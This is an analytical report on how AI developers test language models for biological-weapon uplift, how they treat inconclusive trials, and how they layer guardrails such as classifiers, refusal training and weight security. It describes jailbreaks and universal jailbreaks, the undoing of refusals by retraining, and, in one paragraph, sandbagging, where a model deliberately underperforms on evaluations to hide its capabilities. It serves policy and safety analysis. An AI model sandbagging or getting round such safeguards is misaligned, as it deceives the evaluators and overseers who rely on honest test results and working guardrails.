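A test can show that a model is below the threshold, show that it is above, or be inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 5 percentage points and a trial gives a range of plausible values. If the range runs from −2 to 3, the model is below the threshold, and if it runs from 7 to 15, the model is above it. If the range runs from −3 to 11, the result is consistent with either a harmless model or a dangerous one.

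When a test result is unclear, a regulator can treat the model as safe, require the guardrails that a dangerous model would need, or keep it off the market until better evidence arrives. This choice affects how developers test. If unclear results count as safe, a developer benefits from weak tests, because a small trial has a wide margin of error and can rarely show that a model is dangerous. The developer has a reason to pay for a better trial if unclear results count as dangerous, provided it wants to avoid the guardrails.

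Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold and that, if it is, releasing it with ordinary controls would cause an expected 1,000 deaths. Treating it as safe would then cause an expected 100 deaths. Guardrails that prevent four-fifths of the harm would reduce this to 20. Withholding the model would prevent those 20 as well, but would give up all its benefits. If the guardrails prevent only one-fifth of the harm, 80 expected deaths remain and the case for withholding is much stronger. The numbers are invented, but whatever their values, guardrails are a sensible response to uncertainty only if they prevent much of the harm.

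Developers can also try to avoid reaching the threshold unprepared. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response, which may include moving the alert threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alert threshold was badly set, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google moved it for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

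Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the level of concern. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the resulting rule. A model stayed under the ordinary ASL-2 protections only if Anthropic determined that it was "sufficiently below" the threshold, so an unclear result meant stronger guardrails.

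### What the companies decided

In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its biological threshold to need only ASL-2, but it expected later models to come close and began preparing the stricter protections. Claude Opus 4, released in May, did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red-teamers told the company that the model behaved differently from any they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic did not think it approached the threshold.

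Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections, though it had not determined that it did. Anthropic kept testing and reserved the right to return to the weaker protections if the results allowed. Kaplan told Perrigo that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. A precautionary default still requires some proof, because developers have to show that a model doesn't need stronger guardrails than they have ready.

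Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for the High level. It still treated the system as High as a precaution and released it with the corresponding safeguards.

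Better tests did not soon fill these gaps. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic also found that it could protect its own models without knowing whether they were dangerous, but could not use that uncertainty to persuade other companies or governments to act.

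Anthropic gave the ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its policy that month, along with an unfavourable political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

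Anthropic kept some of its biological commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections at both chemical and biological thresholds. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections of that strength to a wider range of uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard to the industry at the same threshold. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to get round the guardrails reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

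The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so crossing a biological threshold would not by itself trigger either one. The company remains free to pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

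Anthropic then revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, calling the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading expertise to cross the threshold. Two weeks later, the company published its system card, a report on tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

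Those two findings are consistent under the new wording, since a model can help a team greatly without replacing its best scientist, but they would have been harder to reconcile under the old one. The timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to accommodate the model, and the new definition is easier to reason about. Still, a reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" would miss the more important finding that the model gives substantial help to capable attackers.

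By contrast, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that the company's evaluations showed its models had not reached the critical level on its own scale. Google's models may be less helpful to an attacker than its rivals', its threshold may be higher, or it may require more evidence before declaring the threshold crossed. The published thresholds are too vague for an outsider to tell which.

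OpenAI has since applied the same default to computer security. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It later confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing the model in September with restrictions on its cyber features.

### Precaution, or a way round the proof

On a favourable reading, the default worked as intended. Anthropic could not clear a model, had already prepared stronger guardrails, and used them without first having to settle whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that running ASL-3 has been feasible at reasonable cost. Its guardrails have also become broader. The classifiers on Opus 4 blocked a narrow class of harmful information, while those on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks.

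A sceptic can point out that none of these unclear results kept a model off the market. When the tests could no longer clear new models, the companies switched from requiring proof of safety to relying on guardrails. Anthropic then changed its commitments when the guardrails for more dangerous models looked too hard for one company to build alone. Perrigo notes that such policies are voluntary, that the company judges its own compliance, and that the only outside penalty for breaking the policy is possible damage to its reputation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, criticises DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

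The favourable reading seems right about the lower threshold. The guardrails existed, they were aimed at people with modest skills and resources, and the company could afford them. Waiting for a clear trial result before releasing Opus 4 might have delayed it indefinitely.

The sceptic has the better case at the higher threshold. Guardrails that can stop a well-funded team may not exist when they are needed, and Anthropic warned that the strongest measures in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. A default of "add guardrails" is precautionary only if the developer will withhold the model when the guardrails are inadequate. King promised that Google would not launch a model at the critical level without appropriate mitigations, but Google would decide what is appropriate, partly based on what its rivals have already released.

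Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate. This would deal with the conflict of interest but would not make the evidence clearer. The outside body would still have to set its own rule for inconclusive results, preferably before it knew which company's model it would be judging.

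## Producing evidence that a model does not help

Once a regulator has set a threshold and a rule for unclear results, the developer has to produce the evidence. It can ask the model questions, hire experts to attack it, ask people to write plans with and without its help, give them biology problems to solve on a computer, or watch them work with harmless materials in a laboratory. The later tests on this list are generally more realistic, but they cost more and take longer. A developer can run a set of questions on each new version of the model. The largest laboratory trial so far took eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months after it ended.

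Cheap tests of a model's knowledge are more useful for clearing weak models than for clearing strong ones. A model that knows little virology cannot teach anyone much of it, so a low score is fairly good evidence of safety. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a person could do anything with it.

### Questions and expert attackers

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers use to compare models. Some benchmarks test only what a model can recall. Others, which *BioTIER* (2026) classes as applied benchmarks, use tasks closer to real research. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the model's score is compared with those of scientists answering questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of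 biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Developers can therefore no longer use benchmarks of this kind to show that the leading models do not help.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, argue that existing benchmarks measure whether an answer is right but almost never whether it helps the user more than an ordinary search would. The benchmarks also don't distinguish between more and less capable attackers. Many replace notorious pathogens with harmless stand-ins to avoid spreading dangerous information, but the published research on the two kinds of organism differs, so a model's ability with one may not predict its ability with the other.

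Their own benchmark, which covers bacteria, has 1,010 open-ended prompts. In a pilot, 15 experts graded 942 of one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept them. A developer can use grades like these to see which parts of the path to harm a model helps with most. But each expert had to read roughly 200 to 400 answers, so the method takes a lot of expert time, and an expert's opinion of an answer does not show what a novice would do with it.

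Red-teaming is more flexible, because a human tester can follow up a promising answer or try another approach. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming usually ends once the model produces something harmful. Testers rarely check whether anyone could use it, or whether a person with a search engine could have found the same thing. They can therefore show that a model will produce alarming output, but not how much uplift it gives. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have lacked the time or skill to find the problem.

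### Planning with and without the model

Planning exercises add a comparison with people who don't have the model. The organisers divide people into two groups, ideally at random. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and a model. Both write plans for obtaining or using a biological weapon, and experts grade the plans. Nobody handles dangerous materials, although the plans may be sensitive.

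RAND published an early exercise of this kind in 2024, with 45 participants who had varying experience of biology and language models. OpenAI published another that year with 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half undergraduates. Neither exercise found a statistically significant gain, meaning one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare these studies by dividing the score with a model by the score without one. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

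| Exercise | Participants | Model | Ratio of scores | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Not named | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | GPT-4 | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Not published | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not published | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not published | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
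| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not published | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |

In the May 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those in the model groups used Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Anthropic reports that participants with Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. This evidence contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger guardrails.

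The ratio of 2.5 compares scores, not chances of success. If one plan scored 20 out of 100 and another scored 50, the second would not necessarily be 2.5 times as likely to work, because both could contain a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. Outsiders also cannot judge how precise the ratio is without knowing the number of participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two results, 2.1 and 1.5, suggest that the ratio can vary considerably between trials.

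Even so, the trend is probably real. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to models improving between late 2023 and mid-2025. It also concedes that written plans are imperfect proxies because they do not test practical skill, access to materials or persistence.

### Problems on a computer

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, so researchers can set a realistic problem and check the answer instead of asking experts how good a plan looks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices this way on eight benchmarks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours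 for the most involved problems, and those working with models could use several together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The often-quoted figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio; accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

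The exception among the eight benchmarks was a long virology design problem, on which people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If so, much of a model's value on such a problem lies in finding the right source, and giving that source to people without models can make uplift disappear. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence either way.

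The study had other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the questions online. Neither seems likely to explain a gap this large, so the study gives strong evidence that models help with digital tasks, at least for novices who would otherwise have only the internet.

AI agents can now do some digital tasks without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on every task. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the tasks require programming as well as biology, and many good biologists have never learned to program. But the researchers also ran one model's instructions on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequence. A trial that measures only novices' hands-on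 lab work would miss this kind of help.

### Trials in a laboratory

Laboratory trials come closest to testing whether a model helps people do dangerous biology, but only if the task is neither too easy nor too hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had ever worked in a biology laboratory. They were asked to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which is a common and harmless procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

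On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one person without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without o1, but its account of the individual attempts implies two. Experts also briefly helped participants who were stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

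Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, because most people could complete it without AI. Anthropic had the same problem in 2024 with a pilot of eight people doing basic laboratory work. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for the model to help. The pilot provided a little evidence that practical skill is a lower barrier than many people assume.

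*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to have language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

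The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model. The researchers also publicly registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not choose a more convenient one afterwards. Four of the 77 participants with models completed the three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

People with models did better on some individual tasks. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead at 21. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing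 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it is some evidence of modest uplift.

Practical skill, which seemed to be the main obstacle in the trial, may have mattered less than the results first suggested. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the model group appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

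The models' bad advice probably explains some of these errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis makes the original result much less reassuring about current models.

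### What the null result rules out

A *null result* is one in which researchers detect no difference. In the Hong trial, completion was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The standard error measures how far chance would typically move such a difference. Here it is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. It therefore runs from about −9 to +6 points. A rise of 6 points would take the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%, so the trial does not exclude a near doubling.

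Suppose the threshold is a rise of 5 percentage points. The interval includes 5, so the result is inconclusive. A regulator concerned only with increases might prefer a one-sided test, which accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. The upper limit is then about 4.9 points by the simple formula above, but about 5.4 by Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts. The same nine successes would clear the models under one formula but not the other, so a regulator should choose the formula before the trial.

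Even coming this close took some luck, because the model group happened to do slightly worse. Suppose that a model truly makes no difference, and 6.6% of people succeed either way. For an 80% chance of excluding a 5-point rise with the one-sided test, each group would need about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.05² ≈ 305 people.

That is 610 in all, four times as many as took part. With the actual number of participants, the chance of success was only about one in three.

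A stricter threshold requires a much larger trial. Excluding a 1-point rise would take about 7,600 people in each group. A model that gives a little uplift, but less than the threshold allows, is also hard to clear. If the true rise were 2 points, a trial would need about 960 people in each group to exclude a 5-point rise.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected, which left the trial with too few people. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

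This chance of detecting a real effect is called *statistical power*. Researchers often accept 80%, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% for safety trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. In the 5-point example, that would require about 530 people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that researchers use *equivalence tests*, which check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

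They suggest a permissive limit, giving a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. Hong and colleagues' interval for the relative effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so their trial excludes a fivefold rise in completion. The same data can therefore rule out a concerning effect or be inconclusive, depending on the threshold.

A null result is still some evidence that the models do not help. Suppose that before the trial someone thought there was a 50% chance that the models doubled the odds of success and a 50% chance that they did nothing. The chance of a non-significant result is 64% in the first case and about 95% in the second. Learning only that the result was non-significant should lower the probability that the models doubled the odds from 50% to about 40%. The exact counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, would lower it somewhat further.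 The same non-significant result from a trial with 95% power would lower it from 50% to 5%.

### How a demonstration can mislead

Adding participants would not fix a trial in which they failed to get the best performance from the model. Getting that performance is called *elicitation*, and novices are often bad at it. On most of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model working alone beat novices working with models. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. Participants in the Hong trial had four hours of training in using models, while a determined attacker might practise for months. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis.

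Heavier use alone does not seem to be enough, since the people in the Hong trial who used models most did no better at growing cells. Trials could instead include skilled users and a group in which the model works alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. This could overstate the danger from ordinary novices, which is a fair objection if the threshold concerns them, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

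A low score may also result from *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, which could conceal abilities that appear after release. This matters more when a developer is trying to show that a model does not help than in most tests, because the developer wants a low score. A model could sandbag if it recognises a standard benchmark. A trial in which novices ask ordinary questions about harmless laboratory work should be harder to recognise, although this is not certain.

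Refusals can cause the same confusion without any deception. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the long virology problem, they scored each refusal as zero, so a model that could answer but refused would score the same as one that could not answer. Anyone who later bypasses the refusal or steals the weights can still get the answer. Developers should therefore test for uplift with the guardrails off, as Anthropic did, and test separately whether the guardrails work.

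Results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues tested the leading models of summer 2025 but did not publish until February 2026. A regulator could require a new trial for every release, but this would delay each release by months. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Human trials would be run only for cases that look worrying. This is sensible in principle, but there are few past trials so far, and the relationship may not hold for a model much more capable than those in the data.

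The stand-in task may differ too much from the real one. Participants in the Hong trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would, so the trial probably overstates how often novices would succeed. But a model might help with those steps, in which case the trial understates uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks for similarity and checking whether performance on one predicts performance on another. Researchers can check this for pairs of safe tasks, but not for a safe task and the building of a real weapon.

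Finally, publishing the tests can be dangerous. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model in their pilot because it refused so few requests that naming it might have helped an attacker choose a model. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board consider the risks before they published. Such secrecy is often justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claim, and a developer could use it to hide a weak study. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a secure register where independent reviewers can examine a trial's design before it starts. This would help protect confidentiality, though export controls could still limit which experts take part.

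### Is the evidence of risk too immature?

Some researchers think concern about AI and biology far exceeds what the evidence supports. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available studies and concluded that models at the time posed no immediate risk. The first prominent study, from 2023, gave language models to a few groups of students but did not compare the students with people using only the internet. Studies by RAND and OpenAI included that comparison and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for others to judge the result.

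Peppin and colleagues also object that getting information is only an early step towards causing harm. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for the later steps, and they found no study measuring how better information affects those steps. They want research on the whole process and warn against mandating assessments that lack rigour. That warning applies to requiring proof before deployment, because a regulator could end up mandating expensive tests that nobody knows how to interpret.

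Failing to find an effect does not rule one out. RAND's exercise had 15 teams and OpenAI's had 25 people in each group, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect. The review is also nearly two years old. Since then, Anthropic has reported a significant gain on written plans, Zhang and colleagues have found a large one on computer tasks, and Hong and colleagues have found signs of a modest one in the laboratory. It would now be hard to claim that the evidence shows no uplift from language models.

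The objection about the whole path to an attack has held up better. Studies still find the clearest uplift on the tasks furthest from laboratory work. Jia and colleagues doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier, but they base this on expert judgement from about 60 years of combined laboratory work, not on an experiment. Nobody has shown how much a higher score on a plan or a computer task raises the chance of a completed attack, so the published results are still compatible with a tiny increase.

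Tests that are too crude to show that a model is dangerous are usually also too crude to show that it is safe. Peppin and colleagues' argument that the evidence is immature is a good case against anyone who claims to know that AI has greatly increased the risk of a biological attack, but a developer can't use it to show that its new model is below a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that before wide release, governments and developers must choose between demonstrating that a model does not make dangerous biology easier and substantially strengthening its guardrails. The demonstration would currently require a trial several times larger than any yet published, with skilled users and the same model that is awaiting release. Few companies are likely to wait for such a trial, so most decisions about leading models will probably depend on the quality of the guardrails.

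## Designing stronger guardrails and deciding who gets access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, surveys possible guardrails in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It recommends combining several imperfect guardrails that fail for different reasons.

Combined guardrails protect better when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three guardrails misses one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same wording gets past all of them, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third guardrails add nothing. Adding an identity check to a classifier therefore probably helps more than adding a second classifier trained on the same examples.

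### The layers a request meets

The first checks happen before a user asks the model anything. A company can refuse accounts from countries under sanctions, ask users to prove who they are, or release a model to a small group and widen access as it gains confidence in its controls. Location checks are fairly weak, because people can hide where they are and sanctions lists match real threats poorly. Identity checks are more effective, since people who have given their real names may hesitate to seek help with a weapon, and investigators have a name to start from. But identity checks cause delay, deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and do little to stop insiders or criminals who use stolen identities.

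An input classifier then checks the request. Simple classifiers search for keywords. Newer ones are language models trained on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Anthropic bases its examples on written rules it calls a constitution. The classifier estimates how likely the request is to be dangerous, and the system blocks the request if the estimate reaches a threshold the developer has chosen.

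An input classifier can stop people who ask for dangerous help in plain words. But most of the questions it blocks will be innocent, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a million biology questions a day include ten from people planning harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 innocent questions, more than 1,000 for each dangerous one it catches. It may also miss a skilled person whose questions look like ordinary research.

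The model itself may refuse a request that the classifier lets through. Developers train it to do this with examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward the responses that people or another AI system prefer. All the Forum's member companies include refusal training in their published safety frameworks. Refusal training blocks casual misuse and adds almost no delay, though a badly trained model may also refuse harmless questions.

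Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge intact, so anyone who can retrain the model may be able to undo the refusals. Users may also find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its guardrails. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections on Claude Opus 4, notes that effective ways to jailbreak most models' trained refusals were widely known at the time.

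Some developers therefore want to remove the knowledge itself. They can filter it out of the training data or try *unlearning*, which alters a finished model to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. The Forum warns that others can sometimes reverse unlearning with modest effort. It also lists an experimental proposal to train models on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, which could mislead legitimate researchers as well as attackers.

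An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. It can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, which an input classifier might miss. It has to work quickly because the user is waiting, even if a slower classifier would judge better. An output classifier does little to stop an expert who needs only a hint or some help with an ordinary technique, because nothing in the answer looks dangerous.

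When a classifier flags something, the company can refuse to answer, switch to a weaker model, or secretly give slow or poor answers. The Forum calls this last option "tar pitting" and treats it as experimental. It has some appeal because an outright refusal may prompt an attacker to try a less noticeable approach. But if the classifier wrongly flags a virologist, she may rely on deliberately bad answers without knowing to look elsewhere for help. Openly switching to a weaker model does less harm to people the classifier misjudges.

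The company can also review accounts after the model has answered. Since no one is waiting for a response, it can use larger classifiers and human reviewers, and look for patterns across many requests that seemed harmless individually. But it must keep and read customers' conversations, which is a serious intrusion for people with private medical questions or unpublished research. Review also comes too late to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

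Enforcement may mean closing an account or telling the police. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the scientists in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had concealed their locations and purposes, and the company acted on the pattern of their use. However, a company cannot take back an answer its model has already given, and a person it bans may go to a competitor or download an open-weight model.

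All of these checks except the model's trained refusal run on the developer's own systems, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. The thief can also retrain the model to remove the refusal. Developers therefore need to protect the weights as well. They can limit which employees have access, require a second person's approval, and restrict how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes about 28 hours, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

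Such security slows down the developer's own researchers, who need to work with the weights every day. Anthropic believes its controls would make theft very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", but a determined state might still succeed. That state may have little need for the model itself, but it could pass the weights on or fail to secure them.

### How Anthropic combined them

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard calls for protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and to create significant obstacles to them. It did not interpret the standard as a promise to stop every attack.

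Anthropic had in mind an attacker with a basic scientific or technical background who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works on one question would be of limited use to such a person. A *universal jailbreak*, which gets accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a subject, is more dangerous. Anthropic therefore designed its protections to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to quickly shut down any that people did find.

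Anthropic supplements the model's refusal training with classifiers that check requests and answers. To find jailbreaks that get past these defenses, it reviews conversations after the fact and pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It calculates that the top payment equals $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours to find one. It also hires companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen keys to customers' accounts. Anthropic expects to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but more fundamental ones could take weeks or months.

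Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. The gaps would badly disrupt someone who needs steady advice, and the company adds that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. But a 100-day project could still include 10 to 20 days when a jailbreak was available, and a patient attacker might learn a good deal in that time. The estimate also excludes jailbreaks that people keep secret, though Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy one well before the company's own testers discover it.

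Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little help. Someone might get a plan in one short session and then carry it out without the model. The company left such cases out of its main analysis because it judged that a long project would benefit far more from repeated advice. That seems reasonable for novices, who will keep running into problems they do not understand, but it is less reassuring for trained biologists, who can solve most problems themselves and may need help with only one or two.

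Its protection is also weaker against weapons developed in ways it did not anticipate. Classifiers can only cover the routes that the developer specifies, so the developer has to decide how much biology to block.

### Blocking a narrow or a wide set of topics

The narrow classifiers on Claude Opus 4 did not interfere with most biologists' work. When a classifier blocks little legitimate work, few people have a reason to look for a jailbreak, and customers who need the blocked material can apply for an exemption.

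When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help an attacker. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to give programmers and other customers the new model immediately.

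The wide block included a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and with more clinical tasks. It still would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, which left it unusable for professional biology and drug development.

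How broadly a classifier should block questions depends mainly on which attacker the developer is worried about. A novice who wants a weapon will probably have to ask about the weapon at some point, and a narrow classifier can look for that. A skilled team can avoid mentioning a weapon and ask about growing a virus or changing a protein, as vaccine researchers do. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Stopping a skilled team therefore requires blocking a wide range of biology questions.

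Suppose that releasing a model without guardrails would cause an expected 1,000 deaths, and that a narrow block would prevent 60% of them and a wide one 95%. The narrow block would leave 400 expected deaths and the wide one 50, so widening the block is worth it if the additional research it delays would have saved fewer than 350 lives. These figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate any of them, but the example shows that a wide block can be too cautious even when it stops more attacks.

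Starting with a wide block and narrowing it later is usually safer than the reverse, because frustrating a biologist does less lasting harm than giving dangerous advice, which a company cannot withdraw. But commercial pressure, rather than better evidence, may determine how fast the block narrows. An outside tester should therefore see the new rules as well as the company's figure for how many fewer users complain or lose access.

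### Who gets more access

Even a well-designed wide block stops some research that society wants, so developers combine it with managed access. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts more generally.

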